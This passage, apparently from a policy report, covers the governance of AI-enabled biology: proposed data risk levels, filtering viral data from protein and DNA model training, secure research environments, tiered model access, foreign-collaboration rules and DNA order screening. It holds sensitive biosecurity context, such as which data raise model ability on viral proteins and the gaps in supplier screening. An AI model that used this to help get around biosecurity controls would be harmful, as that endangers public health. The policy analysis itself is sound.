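The deadline and the appeal are meant to address complaints about an existing system, in which NIH committees decide who may use certain human genetic data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the committees can take months, that scientists have found some decisions arbitrary, and that an appeal is difficult or impossible. The Board is independent because research agencies and universities have an interest in the work they oversee.

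The proposal also argues that earlier American policies invited inconsistent answers by asking scientists what they could "reasonably anticipate" from an experiment. Yet its own definitions of the levels use the same phrase. BDL-1, for example, covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model general patterns in viral genomes. The Board's detailed rules are supposed to remove the ambiguity, but nobody has written them, and until they exist two committees could put the same dataset at different levels.

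Unlike the July 2026 policy, the data rules would bind all scientists, whoever funds them, which requires legislation. If Congress does not act quickly, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that NIH or a similar agency write the first version, which would bring back the gap between federally funded and private research. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), a shorter article in *Science*, addresses the proposal to life science funders and other organisations as well as governments, so a funder could also adopt the levels on its own.

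### Classifying Project A's data

Most of Project A's data would remain open, but some cases are less obvious than they look.

| Dataset | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements of the new enzymes | BDL-0 | No virus involved |
| Genome of the soil bacterium | BDL-0 | No virus involved |
| Genomes of viruses that attack the soil bacterium | BDL-0 | These viruses infect bacteria, not eukaryotes |
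| Tests of how the related crop bacterium damages plants | BDL-0 | The higher levels cover only viruses |
| New genome of a virus found in the crop | BDL-1 | Plants are eukaryotes |
| Public protein database used to train the enzyme tool | Partly BDL-1 in content, but unrestricted | The proposed rules cover only new data |

The July 2026 policy could treat experiments with the crop bacterium as potential dangerous gain-of-function research, yet the proposed levels would let the team publish the resulting data without restriction. The levels focus on pandemics, which viruses are most likely to cause, so a funder that also worries about crops would have to add its own categories. Investigators should therefore never take a BDL-0 label as evidence that the experiment itself is safe.

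It is largely too late to restrict access to existing viral sequences. Anyone can already download them, copies are widespread, and a new restriction would mostly inconvenience people who obey it. This is less true of functional data, which are comparatively scarce and require expensive laboratory work. New robotic laboratories could produce functional data in much larger quantities, so a funder has more influence over future data than over what is already online.

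Withholding data from the public also makes oversight harder. *The time window before biological AI spreads* points out that outsiders cannot easily judge what a model might gain from proprietary or state-controlled datasets. If restricted collections grow, independent evaluators will need access to them.

### What happens when developers leave data out

The case for restricting data depends on whether a model trained without it performs worse. Two developers have tried leaving such data out when training models they released openly.

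Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California and its partners, is a large model trained on DNA from across the living world. Its developers excluded the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes from the training data. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) reports no correlation between the model's predictions for proteins from viruses that infect people and laboratory measurements of how well those proteins worked. When the researchers deliberately tried to get the model to produce human viral proteins, the results were "effectively random".

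The tests show that Evo 2 is poor at this task, but not how good it would have been if trained on the viral data, because the team did not train an otherwise identical model that included them.

Removing data from a model's training set can weaken one ability while barely affecting a related one. EvolutionaryScale, the developer of the protein model ESM3, trained the open version without viral proteins, proteins from organisms on the federal list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, or keywords related to viruses and toxins. It then compared this version with a model of the same size trained on all the data. The filtered model was substantially worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins and nearly as good on other proteins. But its ability to predict the shapes of viral proteins hardly changed, with an average score of 0.56 out of 1 compared with 0.60 for the unfiltered model.

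*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence. The team, which included researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained protein models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). At each size, they trained one version on all the data and others on data with some or all viral proteins removed.

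The researchers ranked mutations by their predicted effects and compared that ranking with laboratory results, where a correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement. For viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest when the models were trained on all the data, but by only 0.071 when viral proteins were left out. For other proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231. The filter therefore removed nearly two thirds of the gain from a larger model on viral proteins and almost none of the gain on other proteins.

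The loss varied by virus family, and for some families the filter made hardly any measurable difference. On this test, the effect was also clear only in the two largest models, because small models performed poorly even without the filter. Later training can restore almost all of the lost ability, which is a reason to control access to sensitive data as well as exclude it from training.

Excluding viral proteins before training suits a team like Project A's, because an enzyme tool doesn't need them and leaving them out has almost no downside. The measure is much less suitable for a team that designs vaccines, because it removes the ability that team needs.

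In *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) propose a review of risks and benefits before training starts if a model can reasonably be expected to have a dangerous ability, or if its developers plan to train it on any data from BDL-1 to BDL-4. Many biological models have a narrow purpose that their developers know from the start, so reviewers can often judge the likely risk without waiting for test results.

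The data trigger is easier to apply than one based on predicted abilities, but it is broad. Read literally, it would apply to Project A if the team trained its tool on a complete public protein database, since that database includes viral proteins. The team could avoid the review by filtering them out, which is what the proposal is meant to encourage. The July 2026 policy contains no such trigger for purely computational work. Its 2024 predecessor at least recommended a voluntary review of models that could directly enable the design of a dangerous pathogen.

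### Secure research environments

Some researchers have good reasons to use restricted data. A secure research environment, also called a trusted research environment, lets them analyse it without taking a copy. The researcher sends code to the system that holds the data, the system runs it, and staff check the results before releasing them.

Health researchers already work with controlled access to sensitive data. England's OpenSAFELY, which began in 2020, lets approved researchers run analyses on patients' records without seeing the records. The SAIL Databank in Wales and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States use similar arrangements. NIH's All of Us programme, which collects health data from volunteers, sorts its data into public, registered and controlled tiers, with individual genetic data in the controlled tier. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a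 University of Virginia blog post, reports that Bloomfield and colleagues cite All of Us and OpenSAFELY in their *Science* article to argue that graded access is feasible and already familiar to scientists.

Many of these systems organise their rules around five questions, known as the Five Safes. The questions would apply roughly as follows to a team that wanted to train a vaccine-design model on BDL-3 data.

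| Question | What the operator would do |
|---|---|
| Are the people safe? | Confirm identities and require training |
| Is the project safe? | Approve the stated purpose and sign an agreement with the institution |
| Are the data safe? | Provide only the variables that the project needs |
| Is the setting safe? | Run the code on isolated computers and control which software the team installs |
| Are the outputs safe? | Check results for dangerous sequences or instructions before release |

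The last row is much harder for an AI model than for a medical study. A health researcher typically wants to take away a table of averages, which a trained person can check in minutes. A model is millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can read them to see what it has learned. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore recommend that a model trained on highly hazardous data stay inside the environment, where the team could use it and take away checked results, such as a shortlist of vaccine candidates.

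Another limit of the health precedents is that their users mostly run statistics. These precedents show that many people can study thousands of records kept in one place, but training a large model needs far more computing power, and secure environments with that much are expensive to build. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress fund a shared platform that small laboratories could use for a fee. Without one, requiring BDL-3 data to stay in a secure environment would favour large institutions that can afford their own.

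Pannu told Cognitive Revolution that researchers have often been unhappy with government versions of these systems and would prefer universities or large research collaborations to build them to government standards. That might produce better software, but it would also give custody of the data to institutions that want to use it. A funder could instead let a university maintain the system and have an outside committee approve users.

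### Would data levels have slowed the response to COVID-19?

Restrictions do the most damage when speed matters. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), another University of Virginia post, tests the levels against the first weeks of 2020. Researchers openly shared the virus's first genome on January 10. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attaches to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that functional data might have been classified as BDL-3 or BDL-4.

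Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. The post is favorable to the levels but argues that this exception would be hardest to use at the start of an outbreak, when it matters most. In January 2020, for example, a panel would have had to act before anyone knew how far the virus would spread, and perhaps before the panel had ever met.

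The objection is serious for functional data but much weaker for the genome. A genome sequence would be BDL-1, which requires users to register but doesn't require a committee's approval. Users of GISAID, an international database of influenza and other viral sequences, already register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. Early diagnostic tests depended mainly on the genome, so registration would probably have delayed them very little.

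Vaccine designers needed more data, and Pannu explained on the podcast that they could move quickly because earlier research on the related SARS virus had shown which protein to target. A laboratory already approved to use such data could have carried on working, while one that had to apply in January might have waited weeks. Pannu also pointed out that designing the vaccine took far less time than trials and distribution. A delay of a few days would therefore have set back the first injections only slightly, but a delay of several weeks in many laboratories would have been harmful.

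An automatic rule for lifting restrictions would work better than a panel that has to meet first. For example, restrictions could lapse for all accredited laboratories as soon as a health authority reported a cluster of unexplained infections, and the panel could decide later whether to open the data to everyone. A false alarm would then expose the data only to those laboratories, whereas full publication would be permanent.

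### Four risk levels for models

Once a team has trained a model, restricting the original data no longer protects everything the model learned from it. One developer or funder interviewed for an NTI study described biological AI tools as a condensed form of their training data. A team that trained a model on BDL-4 data in a secure environment and then published the model would largely defeat the environment's purpose.

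*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), the report of that NTI study, sets out four risk levels for models. The required checks depend on the model's risk level and on what the user receives. A user might receive the full model, meaning its code, training data and weights (the numbers that training produces). Or the developer can keep the model on its own computers and let users send requests through an application programming interface (API), which returns only the answers.

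| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Learns from sequences across many forms of life, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | The same, with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
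| 4, high | Learns from high-risk pathogen genomes, with new laboratory data on what variants do | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use it |

Above the lowest level, API access calls for checks one step lighter than access to the full model. The developer can justify the lighter checks because it can still limit the number of requests, block those that involve a dangerous pathogen and close an account. An API can also widen access by letting a user with an ordinary laptop run a model that would otherwise need specialist hardware and programming skills.

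The checks build on one another.

- For an identifiable, legitimate user, the host confirms an email address or phone number and a link to an institution or group with a plausible interest in the tool.
- For a user with a reason, the host also verifies identity more firmly, perhaps by video call or government identification. It looks for evidence of scientific work, such as publications or conference appearances.
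- For a user with a specific project, the host also examines grant documents or other plans and may contact someone else at the institution.

Companies already use simpler versions of tiered access. Google DeepMind lets anyone use AlphaFold 3, its model of protein structures, through a hosted service, but gives the weights only to users with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation. Commercial interests partly explain this arrangement, but it shows that a popular scientific tool can have different rules for different kinds of access.

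### Choosing a level for the enzyme tool

The NTI framework gives developers several factors to weigh but no formula. A model should get a higher level if it uses new experimental data, produces working designs unlike anything in nature, or applies to a wide range of organisms. Project A's tool has some of these features. It learns from new robotic measurements, and the team tests its designs in the laboratory. But the data concern harmless enzymes, and the tool may work on only one family of them.

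Level 1 would be reasonable if the team confirmed that the tool performs badly on unrelated proteins. If it performs well on them, level 2 is safer, and the team could offer an API to everyone while giving the weights only to users it can identify. At either level, the team would still need to decide who may connect the tool to the robots, because the NTI checks are meant for users who receive only computer resources. A tool that can also physically produce what it designs needs further oversight.

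Evo 2 is harder to classify under the framework. It closely resembles the example of a level 2 model, whose weights should go only to identifiable users, yet its developers published everything. They could argue that leaving out the viral data lowered the risk to level 1. A critic could reply that a filter with uncertain effects does not justify releasing a model completely. The framework does not settle the dispute, because it leaves the decision to the developers, who usually want as many people as possible to use their work. Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal for an independent arbiter would suit models as well as data, at least for levels 3 and 4.

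### Why nobody can recall published weights

A downloaded copy of a model's weights works without further contact with the developer, and deleting the original from a website does not remove the copies. The developer cannot see what people do with them, and users can remove built-in safeguards. Hanke and colleagues describe models released for download as "irrevocably distributed".

Withholding a model's weights may not help if the team publishes its code and training data, because a skilled user with enough computing power can train an equivalent model. The computing power required is a real obstacle for a model as large as Evo 2 but a small one for a modest academic tool. A team that restricts its weights should therefore decide at the same time whether to restrict its code and data.

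Licences offer more protection than full release but less than hosting. Carter and Butchello suggest that a licence for a level 2 model allow sharing only with other identifiable users, and that licences at levels 3 and 4 forbid sharing. They recommend requiring a signature for the riskier tools, since people often accept terms on a screen without reading them. A licence gives the developer grounds to act against a user who breaks it, but it does not recover the file. For level 4, it would be safer to let approved users work with the weights on a protected system that prevents downloads.

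### The burden on small and foreign laboratories

Checking users takes time that academic laboratories rarely have. Suppose 400 people a year ask to use a tool. Basic checks at ten minutes each would take about 67 hours, while level 4 checks at two hours each would take 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. The laboratory would also have to pay for computers and legal advice, and keep the service running after the student who built it has left.

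Academic career incentives also discourage researchers from restricting access to their work. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, written by an academic who serves on promotion committees, reports that these committees took years to recognise open software as a scientific contribution. The academic believes most would not give similar credit for a managed release. Many journals also require authors to share data and code openly. *Science* made an exception for a Microsoft study of weaknesses in DNA screening, allowing tiered access to its riskiest materials, but few authors have the resources to negotiate this.

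Funders can change these incentives more easily than developers can. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders offer free or cheap hosting to developers who manage access properly, and pay for standard licences and shared platforms. Funders could also give a well-run managed release the same credit as open publication when they judge later applications. Without such support, the framework is realistic for companies and national laboratories but much less realistic for the university groups that build most biological tools.

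Checks can also exclude legitimate users. An institutional email address and a long list of publications are harder to verify for a scientist at a new institute in a poorer country than for a professor at a famous university. The people NTI interviewed wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person rather than software to judge each application. Some expected foreign scientists to hesitate before using a platform run by the American government. One added that scientists might withhold their names for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

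### Vetting users of the Platform

The American Science and Security Platform brings these decisions together because it is meant to provide datasets, models and the computers that train new ones. The White House order behind the Genesis Mission requires the Secretary of Energy to apply "uniform and stringent" data access processes and cybersecurity standards to collaborators from outside the federal government. The Secretary must also establish procedures to ensure "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" for everyone who seeks to use the mission's resources.

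The order sets no deadline for either task and does not specify what vetting should examine. A background check might reveal a false identity or a criminal record, but it would not show whether a qualified biologist has a scientific reason to use a particular dataset. The NTI framework's stricter checks address this gap because they cover the project as well as the person.

The Department of Energy has published plans for a common identity system for the American Science Cloud. Such a system is necessary because an operator cannot enforce a ban if the same person can open a new account at another laboratory. Authorisation also requires deciding what each verified person may use.

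If the department applied the same strict conditions to every dataset, a student who wanted soil measurements would face the checks appropriate for BDL-4 data. A single procedure with different levels of checks would be fairer and would let staff concentrate on the few risky requests.

| Request | What the operator would check |
|---|---|
| Read open enzyme data | Verified identity |
| Use the enzyme tool through the Platform | Verified identity and current affiliation |
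| Download the tool's weights | The tool's risk level and the terms of its licence |
| Train a new model on uploaded data | The level of every dataset and the purpose of the model |
| Use BDL-3 data | An approved project inside a secure research environment |

Export controls and rules on any controlled unclassified information would add separate conditions. Permissions should also expire, because a scientist who had a good reason to use a dataset may later leave the project. A host's logs of admitted users' activity mainly help detect and trace misuse.

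A rule that protects only the Platform's own datasets would not stop a user from uploading a sensitive file from elsewhere and using it to train a model on a federal supercomputer. The department could close this gap by asking applicants for computing time to list their training data, which most applicants in physics or materials science would do in one line. It could then send any plan that includes BDL-1 to BDL-4 data to a review like the one Hanke and colleagues propose.

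A single scientist may have dozens of AI agents making requests at once. If each agent inherits all of the scientist's permissions, one working on enzymes could open a dataset that the scientist is approved to use for an unrelated project. The operator should give each agent its own credentials, limit them to one task and name the person responsible for that agent. Download limits should apply to the combined total for all of a scientist's agents, since fifty agents could otherwise copy a restricted collection by each taking a small part.

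The department has some of the resources to do this well. Staff at American national laboratories told NTI that they could host very large biological models and already had people and procedures for verifying users. This self-assessment concerned collaborations much smaller than the Platform. The department also produces a great deal of biological data, and *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* cites its Joint Genome Institute as a source of major public datasets. The department could therefore test the levels on its own new data before asking universities to adopt them, and publish how many datasets fell into each level and how long the decisions took.

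## Working with foreign partners and under other governments' rules

Some scientists who want an account on the Platform or a copy of Project A's enzyme tool will work abroad. For federally funded biology, the July 2026 policy can rule out a project because of where a partner works or for whom, even if the project poses no biological danger. Working with a foreign partner may also make the project subject to a second government's rules, which can cover things that American reviewers ignore.

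### The American ban and the American assessment

The U.S. Government policy bars agencies from funding "international research of concern", its term for life sciences research that involves an "entity of concern". The ban covers research in a country of concern and research anywhere outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. On this wording, it applies to a listed scientist working in Lisbon but not to the same scientist working in Ohio.

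The July 2026 policy bans funding for all life sciences research in countries of concern, however harmless the work is. According to NIH, its 2024 predecessor barred funding in such countries only for two categories of risky experiment. The earlier policy would have allowed funding for a joint study of wheat genetics in a listed country, but the new one does not.

A funding agency must assess research in another country if the work could reasonably threaten public health, public safety, the economy or national security, and if the country's oversight is inadequate. The agency considers the threat and whether the foreign institution can supervise the work properly. The head of each funding agency decides whether a country's oversight is adequate, so two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same country. Butler Snow points out that the policy sets no uniform criteria for the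 assessment and doesn't explain what happens when an agency finds a deficiency.

It is also unclear how many projects need an assessment. The policy's summary table limits the assessment to threatening research in poorly supervised countries. A later passage tells agencies to confirm, for "other international life sciences research proposals" in general, that the foreign institution meets American standards. On that reading, an agency would have to check the institution even for low-risk research in a well-supervised country, such as a study of moss at a Danish university.

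### Where the computational exemption ends

The policy's exemption for purely computational research does not apply when an entity of concern takes part, so an American team may not use federal money even to model harmless enzymes with a listed university. The rule makes more sense as export control than as a safety rule, because officials are concerned about what the partner would learn, and a partner can learn a great deal from computational work alone.

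But the rule applies to collaboration, and the policy does not count downloading as collaboration. If Project A's team published its model, a listed university could download and run it, even though the team would be forbidden to work with a named partner from that university through a monitored Platform account. This gives teams a reason to publish tools they might otherwise have shared under supervision.

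Agency guidance could reduce the problem by defining when research "involves" an entity of concern. A jointly written paper probably qualifies. It is much less clear whether the term covers a listed scientist who reports a software bug, or one whose published dataset the team uses.

### The list that was due on November 17

Four officials, including the Director of National Intelligence, had until November 17, 2026 to draw up the list of entities of concern. No public list was apparent in late November, and Harvard Medical School's record of rule changes did not mention one. The policy requires publication only "as appropriate", so there may be a list that universities cannot see. Universities must still attest that they have checked each proposal for international concerns.

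Until a list appears, a university can use several older or narrower ones as a guide.

- The 2024 policy's countries of concern were North Korea, Iran, Russia, China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Syria and Venezuela.
- The Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, listed 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran in July, as reported by Smith (2026), in *DOW Names 130 Foreign Institutions in Updated Tech Transfer Watch List*. The department urged researchers to use strict caution before collaborating or sharing data with any of them.
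- A list of "biotechnology companies of concern" is due by December 18, 2026. It restricts equipment and services bought with federal money, according to National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act* (2026), so it could affect where Project A buys its instruments.

None of these lists determines who counts as an entity of concern under the July 2026 policy. A cautious team would ask the funding agency about a particular partner and keep the written answer. Congress may also widen the restrictions. A draft amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would bar the use of any federal research award, in materials science as well as biology, for collaboration with an entity on a government restricted list.

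### Britain relies on the grant holder

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for Britain's research councils, has no counterpart to the ITPRB. Under UKRI's *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, updated in June 2026, researchers and their institutions make the first assessment. Peer reviewers and funding panels must raise any concerns. UKRI can then seek further expert advice, require a formal risk assessment or attach conditions to the award. The grant form also includes a new question about misuse, which UKRI planned to introduce in early 2026, according to its *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of research misuse*.

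The British statement covers AI more fully than the American policy of July 2026 does. Its examples of research with misuse risk include the computational redesign of genes that help a pathogen cause disease, "AI-driven experimental design without human intervention" in work on pathogens or toxins, and unrestricted access to predictive tools that could enable risky research. A British team that plans to publish such a tool therefore has to consider the risks of releasing it, which the American policy does not address.

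The two funders also give scientists different incentives to declare misuse risks. UKRI promises that a declaration will not count against an application, and it will fund risky work that has suitable safeguards. It lists "mirror" organisms among its examples of risky research, whereas the American government refuses to fund their creation. An American scientist who declares a risk faces an outside review that may take months. The British approach probably encourages more declarations, but it leaves much of the judgement to institutions that want the grant.

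Overseas work funded by UKRI must meet both British and local standards, and the stricter standard applies where they differ. UKRI also requires, under its standard grant terms, checks on every collaborator before joint work begins and again if the people, the partner organisation or the risk changes. It will not support new collaborative projects with Russia.

If a grant holder breaches the terms of a grant, UKRI can suspend or end the grant, or recover the money. It suspends a grant immediately if the holder has broken certain laws, including those on export control and sanctions. Other British laws apply regardless of who funds the research. For example, counter-terrorism legislation from 2001 covers laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens.

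The UK government may also legislate on AI. Its July progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), includes a commitment to examine options for a law on dual-use risks from AI-enabled biology. Keir Starmer's government made that commitment but has since left office, so its successor may drop it.

### The European Union asks every field

Applicants for EU research money first assess their own projects. If a project wins funding, this self-assessment becomes part of the grant agreement and can create binding obligations, according to Eureka's *How to complete ethics self assessment* (2026), a guide for applicants to an EU-linked programme. A promise to keep a model on a protected server could therefore become a contractual duty.

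In Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, the European Commission or its funding agency arranges an ethics review, with outside experts for difficult cases. A separate security review covers misuse. Its legal basis is the regulation that established the programme, according to slides from FFG, Austria's research promotion agency. The same regulation allows the Commission to reject or terminate a project that fails its ethics or security requirements.

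The ethics checklist has separate headings for AI and for work in countries outside the EU, and misuse is a possible concern under every heading. The European Commission's *Guidance note — Potential misuse of research* (2021) defines research open to misuse as work whose materials, methods, technologies or knowledge could harm people, animals or the environment. UKRI has adopted this definition, but its own statement covers only biology and medicine. The EU version applies to any subject, so the team behind Project B's alloy model would have to consider misuse before receiving EU money, although no general American rule requires this.

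The description is so general that applicants have to identify the danger themselves. A virologist knows roughly what a reviewer will worry about, but a materials scientist may tick "no" without considering whether the work could be used in missiles.

### China regulates the activity

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, applies to research regardless of who funds it. The law divides biotechnology research and development into high, medium and low risk, and national ministries draw up the lists that define each class. High- and medium-risk work needs official approval or registration, a risk assessment and an emergency plan. Only an organisation legally established in China may carry out this work, so a foreign university cannot run such a project there in its own name.

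The law defines biotechnology broadly, as the use of science and engineering to understand, alter, synthesise or use living things. The definition does not mention AI. A model that designs enzymes could plausibly fall within it, but whether purely computational work needs approval depends on how ministries classify it.

The penalties for prohibited research go well beyond the loss of a grant. Authorities can stop the work, confiscate equipment and technical records, and fine an organisation between 1 million and 10 million yuan, or more if it made large illegal profits. They can also ban the people responsible from that type of work for ten years to life. These are the maximum powers on paper and don't show how often officials use them.

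### What the World Health Organization asks of funders

A partner's country may have no dual-use rules. The World Health Organization (WHO) wrote its 2022 *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* partly for such cases. It covers laboratory safety, the security of dangerous materials and the oversight of dual-use research. UKRI's *Biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk* refers grant holders to the framework and notes that it addresses funders as well as scientists and institutions.

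In its framework, the WHO asks funders to consider possible harm when they decide what to support, to make risk assessment a condition of funding, and to keep checking for risks as the work develops. The framework is voluntary and is most useful as a common starting point. For example, an American agency could ask a foreign university to describe its oversight under the WHO's headings, then compare that description with American standards to find gaps. This would be easier than asking the university to interpret American policy.

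### Export controls on AI models

Joint projects may also depend on AI that a government decides to restrict. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and it would simplify licensing for new open-source exports.

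The proposal would therefore have little effect on a foreign laboratory that downloads a published Chinese model or sends questions to one hosted in China. It would matter more if a Chinese partner wanted to install an unpublished model on a foreign university's computers. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A joint project should allow time for this registration now.

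The United States has already applied export controls to finished models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats this as part of a wider system of government control over releases. For researchers, the practical problem was suddenly losing a tool for 19 days. If Project A lost its general-purpose model this way, the robots would have no model to choose their next batch of enzymes. The team should select and test a substitute beforehand, because an untested one might propose designs outside the project's limits.

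### Project A gains a partner who only runs the model

Suppose a computational biologist at a Brazilian university, who has no laboratory, joins Project A. She will run the enzyme tool on new sequences and send her predictions to the American team, which will make and test the enzymes. The July 2026 policy applies because of the federal grant. Which other rules apply depends on who else funds the work and where it happens.

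| Rules | When they apply | What the team does before she starts |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 policy | Already, because of the federal grant | Checks her and her university against the list of concern, reports her role and asks whether the agency will assess her university |
| UKRI | If a British research council helps pay | Investigates the university, obtains any export licence and considers whether the tool could assist work on pathogens or toxins |
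| EU-funded research | If Horizon Europe helps pay | Declares the AI and the non-EU partner, then meets any conditions from the reviews |
| China's Biosecurity Law | If part of the work takes place in China | Finds out how officials classify it and works through a Chinese organisation if approval is necessary |
| WHO framework | Voluntarily, anywhere | Asks her university for a written risk assessment |

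The American check should be short because Brazil was not on the 2024 list of countries and enzymes that break down crop waste are unlikely to be dangerous. If she makes a substantive contribution, she counts as key personnel, and the team must give the agency her name and affiliation. If NIH were the funder, her work would probably also count as a "foreign component", since Harvard Medical School's summary of NIH's definition includes most collaborations that lead to a co-authored paper.

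If the agency does assess her university, a standard biosafety inspection would reveal little because she handles no organisms. It would be more useful to ask who else can use her account and where she stores the results. The team can make both questions easier to answer by giving her access through the Platform and keeping the model's weights in the United States.

If she moves to a university that later appears on the list, the team must report the change, and the agency can no longer fund the work while she is part of it, even though her task is the same. The operator can close a hosted account the same day, but the team cannot recall weights it has already sent her. The American ban applies whatever safeguards the team offers, whereas UKRI and the EU could accept a riskier partner under stricter conditions.

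If she decided to make the enzymes herself in a Brazilian laboratory, that change would matter more for safety. The agency would have to answer a biosafety question, and the team should settle it before sending any more designs.

### Security and cooperation

Supporters of restriction argue that a laboratory in another country is difficult to supervise. The U.S. Government states in its policy that research abroad must not endanger public health or national security, and Emil Michael's research and engineering office at the Department of War warns that listed institutions put federally funded research at risk. Their best example is the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which received NIH money through an American nonprofit, EcoHealth Alliance, but did not hand over laboratory notebooks that NIH requested. In 2023 the Department of Health and Human Services barred the institute from federal funding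 for ten years. Whatever the origin of COVID-19, the episode showed that an American agency can stop funding a foreign laboratory but cannot force it to open its records.

The American Society for Microbiology argues against broad prohibitions on scientific grounds. In a statement quoted by CIDRAP, it warned that the policy would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats" and to respond to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, nevertheless sees the policy as a step towards bringing other countries up to American standards, a view that is compatible with checks on foreign laboratories.

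The two arguments conflict most directly in disease surveillance, because scientists have to study an outbreak where it occurs. In May 2026 the WHO declared an international emergency over an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Research on samples from such an outbreak could reasonably pose a threat to public health, so an American agency might have to assess the local institution before funding it. The policy's 30-day emergency route applies to the ITPRB's reviews of potential DGOF research but sets no deadline for assessing foreign oversight.

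The assessment could also obstruct efforts to make laboratories safer. The policy counts funding for research capacity, such as high-containment laboratories, as life sciences research, so the agency must judge that an institution can provide adequate oversight before funding it. A laboratory with weak oversight could therefore be refused a grant it needs to improve that oversight. Britain treats weaknesses abroad partly as a reason to spend money. In the year to July 2026, it invested more than £5 million in projects to reduce biological threats in 52 countries.

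Agencies have not yet issued guidance, so the harm to disease surveillance is still only predicted, and the officials who write the guidance could prevent much of it. The security argument is convincing for dangerous pathogen work at an institution that refuses to share its records, but much weaker for outbreak sampling or for a harmless enzyme model that a partner uses through a monitored account. Agencies could set a short deadline for assessments during an emergency and allow grants for better oversight while a laboratory is still improving. Officials compiling the list could also name particular institutions where the evidence allows, since listing a whole country cuts off its public health laboratories along with the ones that caused concern.

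## Screening designs and orders before anything is made

Project A's team will usually buy the DNA that encodes its enzymes from a supplier that makes it chemically. Order screening means that the supplier checks both the sequence and the customer before making the DNA.

Like other checks at the making stage, the screening of nucleic acid orders applies wherever the design came from. The supplier also has the customer's name, payment details and delivery address, and can decline the order. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) traces the idea to 2006, when the government's biosecurity advisers recommended focusing on the point where a digital sequence becomes a physical product.

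It also helps that a few large companies make most of the world's synthetic DNA. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group with a common screening protocol, account for an estimated 80% of global DNA synthesis, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026). Yet *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (Cerles, Dingus-Simmons and Casagrande, 2026) reports an estimate that only about 15% of suppliers worldwide screen their orders. Both figures can be right because the suppliers that do not screen are mostly small. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) found public evidence of screening at only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers, though others may screen without advertising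 it.

### How a supplier decides

Suppose Project A orders the genes for 200 new enzymes. Software cuts each sequence into short, overlapping pieces and compares them with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Most orders have no match in the database.

The supplier also verifies the scientist's identity and checks whether her university exists and could plausibly need the DNA. If an order contains a sequence of concern, federal guidance recommends verifying everyone who will receive the DNA and keeping a record of the transfer, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a health department page.

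If one of the enzyme genes matches a gene in a bacterium on the control list, a person examines the match. The order may still be harmless, because dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with their harmless relatives. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* describes an early disagreement about how to assess matches. Federal guidance in 2010 relied on the single closest match in a public database, while IGSC members had a person review all the matches. The IGSC's method is slower, but it gives the reviewer more evidence.

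The reviewer can ask the scientist or her university's biosafety officer for an explanation. If the answer is convincing, the supplier fills the order. Otherwise it refuses and may report the order to the authorities. For Project A, one email would probably be enough, because the gene encodes an enzyme that breaks down plant fibre and the laboratory has a grant to study such enzymes.

Some customers do not want an outside screener to see their unpublished designs. SecureDNA, a free system that Baum and colleagues built, uses cryptography to keep those designs private. The supplier's computer turns each stretch of the order into a scrambled code, with help from five servers that each hold part of a secret key (any three are enough). The database holds sequences of concern scrambled in the same way and reports only whether any codes match. This hides the customer's design from the database's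 operator and the list from the customer. The check takes less time than loading most web pages.

### From self-attestation to verification

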